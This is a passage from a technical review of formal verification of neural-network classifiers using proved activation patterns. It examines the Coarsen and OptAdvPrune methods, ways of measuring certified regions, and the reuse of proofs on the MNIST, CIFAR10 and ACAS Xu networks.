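The comparison with Coarsen is also uneven because StochCoarsen, as Geng and colleagues describe it, stops when the pattern reaches a target size. Liang and colleagues' algorithm ends by testing each remaining neuron, and this final pass guarantees a minimal result. Geng and colleagues omit this pass from their pseudocode, although their theorem still states that the pattern is minimal and their formula still includes the s + 1 calls. The 532-neuron pattern is proved, but nobody has shown that it is minimal.

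Adding the final pass would take 532 more calls, for a total of 565. That is 25% fewer than Coarsen's 751, well short of the 95% reduction that Geng and colleagues report. For class 0 of the breast cancer network, the total would be 89 calls instead of 102.

### OptAdvPrune

OptAdvPrune uses a heuristic to choose which neurons to fix before it calls the solver. It runs standard attack programs on examples from the dataset to produce adversarial examples. For each adversarial example, it marks every neuron whose state differs from its state in the class pattern. The new pattern fixes only the marked neurons.

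A proved pattern must exclude every misclassified input. If an adversarial example differs from the class pattern in only one neuron, that neuron has to stay fixed, because freeing it would let the example in. If the example differs in several neurons, at least one of them has to stay fixed, but we can't tell which from the example, so OptAdvPrune keeps them all fixed.

This can leave the pattern much larger than necessary. In the two-input network, for example, the starting pattern could be the signature of (1, −1). The counterexample (−1, 0) switches every neuron off, so it differs from the signature in N₁₁ and N₂₁. The counterexample (1, 0.9) differs in N₁₂, N₂₁ and N₂₂. Together they mark all four neurons, so the method frees none. But fixing N₂₁ alone would exclude both counterexamples, since both differ from the signature there, and "N₂₁ on" is a proved pattern.

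The method can also free too many neurons, because the attacks find only some of the counterexamples. The solver then refutes the new pattern, and Geng and colleagues generate more adversarial examples until a check succeeds. For class 0 of the breast cancer network, the first check succeeded, with 61 neurons. The three MNIST digits took 15 to 21 solver calls.

Geng and colleagues describe the marked neurons as an upper bound. This is correct for the number of neurons, since a proved pattern with 61 neurons guarantees that some minimal pattern has 61 or fewer, but not for which neurons the pattern contains. Coarsen's pattern for the same class fixes 31 neurons, and only 25 of them are among the 61. Either the attacks missed six neurons that belong to a minimal pattern, or Coarsen's pattern is not minimal, perhaps because of timeouts. A random choice of 61 of the starting 102 neurons would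 include about 19 of the 31, so the adversarial examples carry some information, but not much.

For the digit 0, the paper gives two figures, 445 and 160, for how many of Coarsen's 480 neurons OptAdvPrune found. The overlap can't be 160, because OptAdvPrune marked 618 of the 751 starting neurons and missed only 133, so it must share at least 347 with Coarsen's pattern. For class 0 of the breast cancer data, Geng and colleagues also give two figures for how many neurons the method found, 43 in the text of the longer version and 61 in its table. The published paper uses 61 throughout.

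### Two meanings of "essential neuron"

Geng and colleagues call the neurons that OptAdvPrune looks for "essential", but they define the term in two incompatible ways. Their verbal definition is that a neuron is essential if it cannot be freed in any minimal pattern, which suggests that every minimal pattern fixes it. Their formula instead takes the union of the minimal patterns, so a neuron is essential if at least one minimal pattern fixes it, and they confirm that they mean the union.

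The two definitions agree if there is only one minimal pattern, but otherwise they can differ completely. In the two-input network, the minimal patterns that agree with the signature of (1, −1) are "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" and "N₂₁ on". These have no neuron in common, so no neuron is essential by the definition in words, while N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₂₁ are all essential by the formula.

In this example, knowing the essential neurons would not make it trivial to find a minimal pattern, although Geng and colleagues write in the longer version that it would. The definition in words gives the empty pattern, which proves nothing. The formula gives a proved pattern of three neurons that isn't minimal, so one would still have to test which neurons to free. Liang and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling anything in at least one minimal solution "dependent", and they count these separately from the size of the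 largest minimal solution.

A neuron's membership in a minimal pattern shows that one particular proof depends on it, but other proofs may not. Geng and colleagues present essential neurons as evidence of which neurons make a prediction robust, including in VGG-19, an image classifier too large for them to verify. Yet their formula counts N₁₁ as essential even though "N₂₁ on" proves class 1 without fixing N₁₁.

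## How large are the certified regions?

Freeing neurons enlarges the region of a proved pattern, but the number of neurons left in the pattern doesn't show how large the region is. Researchers measure its size either by counting the real examples in it (support or test coverage) or by measuring space (ball radius or volume). A region can be large by one of these measures and tiny by another.

### What each measure can show

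A pattern's support is the number of inputs in a dataset, usually the training data, that follow the pattern. It can be used to identify the patterns that matter most for those data. But support grows with the size of the dataset, and ranking patterns by support favours those that happened to have high support in that sample.

Test coverage avoids this bias by using new examples to estimate how likely an image of a class is to follow the pattern. If 959 of 1,135 test images do, the estimate is 84%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The estimate applies only to images from the same source, and the property is guaranteed for those that follow the pattern only if a solver has proved it for the pattern's whole region.

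Ball radius measures how far one can change a known input in any direction without losing the guarantee. For a closed pattern, the radius of the largest ball around the input that fits inside the region is easy to calculate. Each of the pattern's inequalities has the form W·X + b ≥ 0 (after a change of sign where necessary). If every coordinate may change by up to the same amount, the input's distance from an inequality's boundary is W·X + b divided by the sum of the absolute weights in W. The radius is the smallest of these distances.

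The certified radius depends heavily on the input. In the two-input network, the region where N₁₁ is on and N₁₂ is off fills a quarter of any disc around the origin. A ball of radius 0.5 around (0, −1) fits inside this region. The input (1, −1) has the same activation pattern but lies on the region's edge, so its certified radius is zero.

Volume counts all possible inputs equally, and almost all possible images look like noise. Many regions also extend to infinity, so volume makes sense only within fixed limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. The ten-by-ten MNIST network is an extreme case. Its first layer computes ten sums from 784 pixels, so an image can change in at least 774 independent directions without affecting any neuron or score. Even a pattern that only one training image follows therefore certifies a vast set of images, hardly any of which look like digits.

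### Supports on the small MNIST network

Gopinath, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of the paper on property inference, set out to find regions that group similar inputs. The 22 closed patterns for the ten-by-ten network mostly fail to do this. Their supports range from 1 to 3,904 images, but half cover fewer than 20 images, and none is for the digit 7.

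Layer patterns have much larger supports. Six of the eight that Gopinath and colleagues list have supports between 3,075 and 5,333, or roughly 53% to 90% of the training images for the relevant digit.

The other two supports are hard to believe. The reported support is 19,962 for a pattern for 0 and 18,735 for a pattern for 1, but MNIST contains only 5,923 training images of a 0 and 6,742 of a 1. Support counts every image that follows the pattern, whatever digit it shows, so these counts are possible. But if both patterns are proved, the network misclassifies at least 26,000 training images as 0 or 1, and its accuracy on the training set is at most 57%. Gopinath and colleagues report no accuracy for this network and do not explain the two counts. They may have added up overlapping groups of images, as the impossible total in their ACAS Xu table also suggests. Either way, these two supports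 are poor evidence of large certified regions.

The two highest remaining supports, 5,333 for a 0 and 5,145 for a 6, are also in some doubt. Both patterns are in the seventh layer, and Gopinath and colleagues used the short check that ignores the earlier layers. Such a check can normally prove only one class per layer. At least one of the two patterns therefore lacks a proof, unless the scores for 0 and 6 tie when all the layer's values are zero, or the solver also had limits on how small or large those values could be.

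### Fitting boxes inside a region

A list of inequalities is hard to read, so Gopinath and colleagues look for a box inside the region, defined by a minimum and maximum value for each input. Every point in the box has the certified class.

Linear programming can find such a box because each inequality only has to be checked at one corner. For example, if the inequality is 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 5, the left side is largest where x₁ takes its highest value in the box and x₂ its lowest. If that corner satisfies the inequality, the whole box does. Each of the pattern's inequalities therefore becomes one linear condition on the ends of the intervals. The solver then maximizes the sum of the intervals' widths, keeping each interval within the range of values seen among inputs that follow the pattern.

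Maximizing the sum of the widths doesn't always maximize volume, and it can produce a box with no volume. For the earlier pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", with both inputs between −1 and 1, the conditions are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 (a linear program has to use ≥ in place of >). The sum of the widths is largest when x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ is fixed at −1. The widths then add up to 2, but the box is a line segment with no area. The largest possible area is 0.5, from a box with x₁ between −0.5 and 0.5 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5, but its widths add up to only 1.5.

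Gopinath and colleagues list 20 of the ACAS Xu boxes they computed for their 3,600 proved closed patterns, and 18 of them fix at least one input to a single value. Sixteen fix the intruder's relative heading at −3.14, the lowest value it can take, and the other two fix the intruder's speed at zero. Five of the 18 fix two inputs.

The objective may have pushed the heading to the end of its range, as in the example. But if all of a pattern's followers had the same heading, the width would have been zero from the start. Rounding to two decimals could also make a very small width appear as zero. The two boxes with nonzero volume each occupy roughly a millionth of the range of situations the network handles, though the regions containing them may be much larger. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the widths would give the box with the largest volume, and this is still a convex problem that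 standard solvers handle well.

A set with no volume can still be informative, because an expert can judge whether the network's advice there is right. In the first box, the intruder is between 39,688 and 60,760 feet away, almost exactly at right angles to the drone's course, and flying in the opposite direction to the drone. The drone's speed is between 491 and 1,176 feet per second, and the intruder's is between 242 and 382. The network advises "clear of conflict" throughout this box.

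Gopinath and colleagues also tried fixing as few input values as possible. They started from one input that follows a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" and freed its values one at a time while the pattern still held. With a distance of 48,608 feet, an angle of −3.14 and a heading of −2.83, neither aircraft's speed matters. Experts confirmed that this property was valid and new to them. The set fixes three of the five input values, so its volume is zero too.

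### The proof for the digit 1

Norm balls certify very few new images, because two images of the same digit usually differ greatly in at least one pixel. Geng and colleagues found that even the two closest images in each MNIST class differ by clearly more than 0.05, the largest radius in the MNIST problems of the 2021 verification competition. For one image of a 1, the closest training image of a 1 is 0.53 away, but an adversarial example lies only 0.2 from that training image. No verifier could certify a ball around the training image large enough to include the other image, because the ball would also contain the adversarial example.

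Marabou's proof for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 avoids this problem because it applies to every input that follows the pattern, however far that input is from any known image. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1.

Geng and colleagues describe this in their abstract as recalling 84% of the data on MNIST, which makes the result sound broader than it is. The 959 images are 84% of the test images of the digit 1, but only 9.6% of all 10,000 test images. The paper reports no whole-region proof for any other digit. The digit 1 was also a favourable choice, because images of it resemble each other more than images of other digits do.

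At least one other digit's pattern cannot be proved. In a later experiment on the four-layer MNIST network, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99 but is classified as 4. The search covered only a ball around one image, but a single counterexample is enough to show that the pattern does not guarantee class 9 throughout its region.

It is also unclear whether the 84% describes the same network as the proof. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 and write that the proved pattern for 1 disagrees with this label, which presumably means that the image follows the pattern. Yet by their counts, no test image of a digit other than 1 follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99. They used two MNIST networks, so the proof may belong to one and the counts to the other.

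### Patterns combined with norm balls

If a solver can't prove a pattern on its whole region, it may still prove the pattern on the part inside a norm ball. Geng and colleagues tested this on seven images from the 2021 competition for which the network was known to misclassify an input in the surrounding ball.

With the coarse patterns (δ = 1.0) and a radius of 0.05, Marabou ruled out every rival for only one of the seven images. With the patterns at δ = 0.99, it did so for all seven. When the radius grew to 0.3, it still succeeded for six, failing only on the image of a 9 that led to the counterexample above. Two of the six are images of a 1, for which the ball adds nothing if the whole-region proof applies to the same network. In that case, the new evidence comes from two images of a 0, one of a 7 and one of a 9, the last on the six-layer network.

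The second set of tests used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons that classifies CIFAR10 colour photographs. These proofs are weaker because they rule out only one rival class per image, following the competition's rules. The table shows how many of the seven images had that class ruled out.

| Radius ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
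| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

(Marabou timed out for two of the four images in the middle cell, but its proofs at the larger radius of 0.12 cover them too.)

Geng and colleagues remark that the step from 0.012 to 0.12 makes the input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger. This is the increase in the volume of the ball, because a CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each) and the ball becomes ten times as wide in each of those dimensions. The proof covers only the inputs in the ball that also follow the pattern. If the pattern confines those inputs to a thin slice, the certified set grows much less than the ball. Nobody measured how much of the ball follows the pattern, so the true increase in the certified set is unknown.

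The overlap could even be empty. Geng and colleagues use a definition that requires the network to classify the central image correctly, but doesn't require that image to follow the pattern. At δ = 0.90, fewer than 8% of MNIST test images follow the pattern for their digit. Geng and colleagues don't give the share for CIFAR10 or specify whether the seven photographs follow their patterns. If a photograph doesn't, the proof doesn't cover it and may not cover any input at all.

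### Coverage after freeing neurons

In 2025, Geng and colleagues reported that freeing unnecessary neurons raises MNIST test coverage to between 97% and 99%. The size of the improvement depends on the coverage of the starting patterns. They give two sets of figures for that starting coverage, one in the main table and the other in the appendix rows for other digits. Those appendix rows appear to be copies of the rows for 0, 1 and 4.

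| Digit | Start, main table | Start, appendix | Start, 2023 paper | After Coarsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.51% | 80.51% | 79.1% | 98.78% |
| 1 | 70.11% | 85.11% | 84.5% | 98.59% |
| 4 | 75.24% | 80.24% | 78.0% | 97.45% |

The appendix figures are probably the correct ones. They are close to the results from 2023, and they correspond to whole numbers of test images (789 of 980, 966 of 1,135 and 788 of 982). The main table's figures don't correspond to whole numbers; for example, 70.11% of 1,135 is 795.7 images. The decimals are the same in both sets, which suggests that the main table has the wrong digits before the decimal point. If so, Coarsen raises coverage of the digit 1 to 99% from 85%, rather than from the 70% in the main table.

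OptAdvPrune can't lower coverage below that of the starting pattern, because it only frees neurons, and every image that follows a pattern also follows a coarser version of it. Geng and colleagues' main table shows higher coverage for OptAdvPrune than for the starting patterns, so their statement that it loses more than five percentage points of coverage can't be right.

The results for the breast cancer classifier are more consistent. Coarsen raises test coverage from 81.4% to 95.4% for class 0 and from 80.3% to 94.4% for class 1. These percentages match a test set of 114 cases, in which coverage rises from 35 to 41 of the 43 class 0 cases and from 57 to 67 of the 71 class 1 cases, a total gain of 16 cases.

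### Whole regions or only parts of them?

The images in these coverage figures are certified only if the solver proved each pattern on its whole region. Neither version of the 2025 paper specifies whether Marabou did this for MNIST or checked only the part of each region inside a norm ball.

The whole region is the more likely answer. The published paper defines only that claim, and in the longer version's abstract Geng and colleagues say they aim to verify "global robustness", though in the published abstract they write only of "robustness properties". The 2023 proof for the digit 1 at least shows that Marabou can handle a whole region on a network of this kind.

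If the proofs covered only the pattern's overlaps with balls, a test image would have to follow the pattern and also lie in one of the balls to count as covered. According to Geng and colleagues, balls with a radius of 0.2 contain none of the MNIST test images, so the certified coverage with balls of that size would be zero rather than 98%.

The results for the digit 9 don't help to show whether the 2025 proofs cover whole regions. The 2023 paper contains a counterexample to the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99, apparently on the same four-layer network, so a whole-region proof for 9 in 2025 would contradict it. The 2025 appendix lists a proved pattern for 9, but with the figures for the digit 4.

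### A slice of the collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu allows a more direct comparison because one can draw part of its input space and measure areas. In the 2025 paper, Geng and colleagues plot the situations in a head-on encounter for which the network advises "weak left" and measure how much of this irregular area each method certifies.

| What the method certifies | Share of the "weak left" area |
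|---|---|
| Norm balls around three inputs | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns for the three inputs | 7.64% |
| One pattern learned from all three inputs | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole area | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after freeing neurons | 32.43% |

A single pattern for all three inputs covers more of the input space than three separate patterns do, because it fixes only the neurons on which the inputs agree. Its region therefore includes points between and around the three inputs.

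With the same three inputs, the pattern covers 10.61% of the area and the balls cover 4.23%, so the pattern covers about 2.5 times as much. This is the fair comparison, because the patterns that reach 26% and 32% used inputs from the whole area, and balls around those inputs would also cover more than 4%. Freeing neurons enlarged the certified area by 23%. Two thirds of the area still has no guarantee, and the result describes only one kind of encounter, not all five inputs.

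### How the volume estimate works

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues estimate that Coarsen enlarges the regions by a factor of 10⁸ for the digit 0, 10⁶ for 1 and 10⁹ for 4. The estimated factors are 10⁵, 10³ and 10⁶ for StochCoarsen, which frees fewer neurons, and 10² for all three digits for OptAdvPrune.

In 784 dimensions, these factors represent little growth along each axis. If a region becomes 2.7% wider along every axis, its volume grows by a factor of 1.027⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁹. The breast cancer classifier has only 30 input features, so its reported factor of 10⁵ corresponds to a region that is 47% wider along every axis.

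The estimate itself has three steps:

1. Among the training examples that follow the pattern, choose the most central one, meaning the one whose greatest distance to any of the others is smallest.
2. From this point, move along each axis in both directions and use binary search to find where the region ends.
3. Multiply the widths found along all the axes.

The result is the volume of a box, which the region may not fill. Suppose the region is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Measured through the centre, it is 2 wide along each axis, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the diamond's area is 2. In three dimensions the same shape is an octahedron, which fills a sixth of its box. In n dimensions it fills 1/n! of the box.

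For a convex region, the estimate can be too high by a factor of up to n!, because the region must contain the two end points found on each axis and everything between them, and the resulting shape has exactly 1/n! of the box's volume. This factor is 120 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, about 10³² for the breast cancer data and about 10¹⁹³⁰ for MNIST.

The estimate can also be too low. For example, the diagonal band of the unit square in which x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.1 has an area of 0.19. But from the centre one can move only 0.1 in either direction along each axis before leaving the band, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio of the true area to the estimate grows without limit as the band narrows.

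Geng and colleagues report ratios of two estimates, so some of the error may cancel out, but it need not. For example, if a diamond grows until it fills its box, its widths along the axes stay the same and the estimated growth is zero, even though in 784 dimensions the true volume increases by a factor of about 10¹⁹³⁰. The central point may also change between the two measurements, because more training examples follow the coarser pattern. Geng and colleagues warn that a point near a corner would strongly bias the result.

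Class patterns add another difficulty, because their regions may have gaps or separate pieces. In the earlier one-input network, the pattern "C on" holds for x < −1 and for x > 1. If x can range from −3 to 3, a binary search from x = 2 may find that the pattern also holds at x = −3 and count the gap between −1 and 1 as part of the region. For other regions, the search may stop at the first gap and miss the parts of the region beyond it.

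The regions cannot have shrunk when Coarsen freed neurons, because a coarser pattern's region contains the finer one's. The estimates support little more than that. For ACAS Xu, one could instead get an unbiased estimate of a region's volume by drawing random inputs and counting how many follow the pattern. This would not work for MNIST, because random images would almost never follow a pattern that fixes hundreds of neurons.

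### Starting from the output

The preimage of class 7 is the set of inputs that the network classifies as 7. A pattern for 7 can certify at most this whole set, so the natural measure of the pattern's size is the share of the preimage it covers. The work on patterns reports this share only for the ACAS Xu slice.

Preimage approximation is an attempt to describe this set directly. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Marta Kwiatkowska, 2023) presents a method that fills the preimage from the inside with polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat faces. Where the fit is poor, the method divides the input range further, either by the value of an input or by the state of a ReLU neuron. Splitting on neurons produces activation patterns, as in branch and bound, and the method keeps both sides of each split.

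The polytopes do not overlap, so the method can add their volumes to find what proportion of a bounded input range has the desired output. However, it starts from a range that the user chooses, and a large range with many inputs may need very many polytopes.

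## Can a pattern be reused to prove other properties?

The region that a pattern certifies is rarely the one an engineer wants to verify. A requirement for a collision-avoidance network might be that the advisory is "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is distant and slow. This has the form A ⇒ B, where A is a condition on the inputs and B is an output property. A pattern already proved to imply B can shorten the proof if every input that satisfies A follows the pattern.

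### Splitting a proof at a layer

Gopinath and colleagues prove that an input condition A implies an output property B by splitting the proof at a layer pattern σ. They prove A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B, which together give A ⇒ B. The proof of A ⇒ σ needs only the layers up to and including σ's. For each neuron that σ fixes, the solver checks whether any input satisfying A puts the neuron in the other state. The proof of σ ⇒ B doesn't depend on A, so for a new input condition A′ with the same B, they can reuse it and prove only A′ ⇒ σ.

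In the two-input network, "N₂₁ on" implies class 1. When x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 0, N₁₁ is at least 1 and N₁₂ is at most 2, so the weighted sum of N₂₁ is at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·2 = 0.1. N₂₁ is on throughout this box, so the network predicts class 1 there. In a second box, with x₁ between 5 and 6 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the sum is at least 0.5·4 − 0.2·7 = 0.6, so the network also predicts class 1 there, and we don't need to check the scores again.

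The proved pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" doesn't help with the first box, because the box contains (2, 0), which switches N₁₂ on. When A ⇒ σ fails, A ⇒ B may still be true, but proving it requires another pattern or a direct proof.

Gopinath and colleagues compare σ to an interpolant. In program verification, an interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part of a program, rules out an error in the rest, and mentions only variables that both parts share. In a network, the shared variables are the values of the neurons in σ's layer. Strictly speaking, σ is an interpolant only if σ ⇒ B can be proved from the later layers alone, as in the short check. The decomposition rule also allows proofs that use the earlier layers.

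*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies similar reasoning to whole systems. It shows that one component has a property under some assumption, and that another component guarantees the assumption. The main difficulty there is finding a suitable assumption. Inside a network, a pattern learned from data can serve as a candidate assumption, and learning it takes little computation.

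### Three ACAS Xu properties

Gopinath and colleagues tried the rule on three properties of one ACAS Xu network, all with "clear of conflict" as B. The definitions here come from a corrected version of their paper. In Property 1, the intruder is far away to the left and flies in nearly the opposite direction to the drone. Property 2 has almost the same heading but allows the intruder to be on either side and covers a much wider range of distances and speeds. In Property 3, the intruder is distant and slow, at any angle. For each property, they trained decision trees on every layer and chose the pattern that covered the most training inputs in A. This was the same fifth-layer pattern for all three properties.

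| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 36,000 to 60,760 | 12,000 to 62,000 | over 55,947 |
| Relevant training inputs that follow the pattern | 195 of 195 | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
| Direct proof with Reluplex | 31 minutes | none in 12 hours | 5 hours |
| Checks on closed patterns | not needed | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Longest check on the rest of A | not needed | 2 h 10 min | 1 h 30 min |
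| Proof by the decomposition rule | 7 minutes | not possible | not possible |

The rule worked as intended for Property 1. Reluplex took five minutes to prove σ ⇒ B for the strengthened pattern discussed earlier, and two minutes to prove A ⇒ σ. Another property whose inputs all follow the strengthened pattern would need only its own proof of A ⇒ σ. If each of these proofs took two minutes, ten such properties would take 25 minutes instead of more than five hours.

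Properties 2 and 3 have the same B, but the stored proof did not help prove them. About 31% and 42% of the relevant training inputs, respectively, don't follow the pattern, and any one of them is a counterexample to A ⇒ σ. Gopinath and colleagues therefore extracted the closed patterns of the training inputs that do follow it, and proved B for the part of A inside each pattern's region. They then fitted boxes inside these regions, split what was left of A into pieces, and proved B on each one directly.

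Neither step uses σ ⇒ B. Reluplex had proved this implication only for the strengthened pattern, and an input that follows the original pattern may not follow the stronger one. So the study applied the decomposition rule once and never reused a stored proof. In the Prophecy paper, Gopinath and colleagues repeat that a pattern can be reused for other properties with the same B, but this claim follows from the logic, not from an experiment.

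### How much did the pattern contribute?

The times for Properties 2 and 3 compare many parallel jobs with a single run. If every job had its own processor and the two steps ran one after the other, Property 2 took a little over three hours and Property 3 about an hour and a half. Gopinath and colleagues don't report the total computing time. For Property 3, if just four of the jobs on the rest of A took as long as the longest, those four together used six hours of computing time, more than the direct proof.

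The closed patterns in the table are probably the 3,600 discussed earlier, because the inputs covered for the two properties (5,276 and 256) add up to 5,532, exactly the number of inputs behind those patterns. By the earlier estimate, they should need about 60 hours of computing, but the checks finished in about 66 minutes. The server's eight cores alone can't explain that difference, so either the checks were much faster when restricted to A, or the jobs ran on more machines.

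It is also unclear how much of A the boxes removed. Most of the published boxes have no volume, at least after rounding, and removing one leaves just as much to prove. The paper also doesn't compare its method with cutting A into pieces and running a direct proof on them in parallel without patterns, which would isolate the pattern's contribution.

The larger problem is that the baseline, Reluplex, dates from 2017, and faster tools existed before the 2019 study. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) timed Reluplex, ReluVal and Neurify on the standard ACAS Xu properties. These include Property 2, which has the same inputs, output and network as in the 2019 study, according to the definitions in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). Reluplex proved it in about 61 hours, ReluVal in 47 seconds and Neurify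 in 1.5 seconds. Neurify also proved Properties 1 and 3 in 1.2 and 0.13 seconds, but for other ACAS Xu networks.

Current verifiers handle this network family just as easily. The annual verification competition uses 186 ACAS Xu problems, including Property 2. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and the organizers allowed 116 seconds per problem. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the verifier nnenum solved most of the problems in one to three seconds, while α,β-CROWN typically took six to nine.

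So the decomposition is no longer needed for ACAS Xu, but it could still be useful on networks with many inputs. ReluVal is fast because it repeatedly halves the input ranges, which works well with five inputs but badly with MNIST's 784. Wang and colleagues found that ReluVal always timed out on MNIST with larger input ranges. Neurify does better, but much of its advantage comes from splitting on neurons, so its search already uses a form of activation pattern.

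### Templates with upper and lower limits

Later work reuses proofs at an intermediate layer, using intervals of neuron values instead of on/off states. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) considers many queries about one input. For example, each query might be whether the class stays the same under arbitrary changes to a small patch of the image, with a different patch position for each query. The verifier first builds a few templates, each of which gives an interval for every neuron in some layer, and proves that the later layers produce the right class for all values in those intervals. For a new query, it computes intervals only up to that layer. If they fit inside a template, the proof is complete.

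Like Prophecy's boxes, these intervals make the proof about the later layers easier than on/off states do, but they exclude queries that would match a pattern. A statement about either a template or a pattern can come from any source without affecting soundness, as long as somebody has proved it.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examine when this saves time. Suppose that the network has L layers of equal cost, the template sits after layer k, and a share ρ of the queries fits. If we ignore the cost of making and comparing templates, the speedup is

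1 / (1 − ρ·(L − k)/L).

With seven layers, a template after layer 2 that catches 60% of queries gives a speedup of 1.75. After layer 5, even a 95% match rate gives only 1.37, since most of the work is already done. Match rates are generally higher in later layers, which is where a match saves least. (Equal cost per layer suits verifiers that pass estimates forward once. An exact solver can gain far more from a shorter network, because each extra undecided neuron may double the number of cases.)

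In their main experiments, Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries per network. A fixed policy from earlier work, which used one template at each of two early layers, ranged from 1.91 times faster to 14% slower than using no templates. On a CIFAR10 network with ordinary training, no queries matched a template. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image and uses no templates if too few match. It was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed policy.

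To explain the differences, they count "jointly stable" neurons, which provably keep one state throughout the query's region for most or all of the queries. An on/off pattern σ that serves many queries can fix only neurons that are stable in all of them, because A ⇒ σ holds only if every neuron in σ keeps its required state throughout A. In most of the networks, few first-layer neurons were jointly stable and many more were in later layers, which fits the choice of the fifth layer for ACAS Xu.

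In the CIFAR10 networks without certified training, many neurons in early layers were jointly stable, but hardly any queries matched a template because their intervals differed too much. Das and colleagues did not try on/off patterns, which would ignore such differences but make σ ⇒ B harder to prove.

### Reusing what a solver has ruled out

A solver also produces patterns while it searches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a version of Marabou that stores "conflicts", which are combinations of neuron states that the solver has ruled out. If no counterexample in A follows a combination, every input in A that follows it has property B. A conflict is therefore a proved pattern for the region A, and the solver finds it without any data.

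Conflicts stay valid when the next query refines the last one, such as by asking the same question about a smaller A. The method made verification up to 1.9 times faster on tasks that generate long series of such queries, including the search for the largest safe norm ball. Coarsen also sends Marabou hundreds of related queries, but the method doesn't directly suit it because each neuron that Coarsen frees makes the region larger.

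Reuse is also possible when A stays the same and B changes. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) computes the exact set of outputs that a network can produce from A. Two of the standard ACAS Xu properties share an input region, so the set computed for one can also be used to check the other.

### When the network changes

A proof concerns one particular set of weights. After fine-tuning (further training on new data), the old pattern is only a candidate again, but splitting the proof at a layer can save part of the work:

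| Layers that changed | A ⇒ σ | σ ⇒ B |
|---|---|---|
| only those after σ's layer | still valid | needs a new proof |
| only those up to σ's layer | needs a new proof | still valid if the proof used the later layers alone |
| both | needs a new proof | needs a new proof |

If only the later layers changed, the same inputs still follow σ, so its support and coverage are unchanged. If the earlier layers changed, the region has moved, and one has to measure both again.

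Pruning, which removes neurons or connections to make a network smaller, can leave a proof intact. Suppose σ fixes a neuron as off and the proof of σ ⇒ B uses only the later layers. Removing the neuron has the same effect on those layers as an output of zero, which the proof already covers, so the proof remains valid and σ no longer needs its condition on that neuron.

In the two-input network, removing N₁₂ turns the proved pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" into "N₁₁ on", and its region grows from a quarter of the plane to half. The pruned network classifies some of the added inputs differently from the original. For example, it puts (1, 0.9) in class 1 instead of class 2. The proof guarantees the pruned network's answer, but doesn't guarantee that the original network gives the same one. If σ requires a neuron to be on, no input can satisfy σ after that neuron is removed.

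Quantisation, or rounding the weights, usually changes all layers slightly. A proof that allows for small errors in all the weights, as Tumlin and colleagues do, already covers the rounded network. Otherwise both A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B need new proofs. The old statements are often good candidates because the changes are small. Das and colleagues note that earlier work used templates effectively on quantised networks.

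Some verifiers, such as Elboher and colleagues', merge neurons to make the network smaller and split them again if the smaller network produces a false counterexample. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) keeps facts from the smaller network that remain true after the split. This is possible because the exact relationship between the two networks is known, and the layers before the split neurons are identical.

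Fine-tuning and compression offer no such guarantee, so an old proof serves mainly as a guide. *MUC-G4* (2025) presents a method for pruned and quantised networks that builds on conflict learning. It points out that earlier methods typically repeat the original sequence of splits, assuming it suits the new network equally well. A poor sequence slows verification but cannot make the result wrong, as long as the solver rechecks every case with the new weights.

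## Can a pattern specify what a network should do?

A specification states what a system should do, and it is a test only if the system could fail it. Gopinath et al. and Geng et al. propose that a proved pattern can itself be a specification, as well as a step in proving one. But the pattern comes from the trained network, so it may only describe what the network already does.

### Data or representation as specification

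Geng and colleagues use the term "data as specification" for the usual approach of placing norm balls around labelled examples. They compare it to overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Even the largest balls in the 2021 verification competition were too small to reach from one MNIST image of a digit to another.

They call their alternative "neural representation as specification" because it groups images by the states of neurons instead of pixel values. Ideally, an input would follow a class's pattern if and only if it belongs to that class. They describe their proved pattern for the digit 1 as "a candidate machine-checkable definition" of that digit in MNIST, since a program can check whether any new image follows it.

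Gopinath and colleagues start from a similar problem. Developers of safety-critical software normally work from written requirements, but a network learns from examples, often with no written requirements. A pattern and its output property could supply the missing requirement after training, as a contract of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output has this property."

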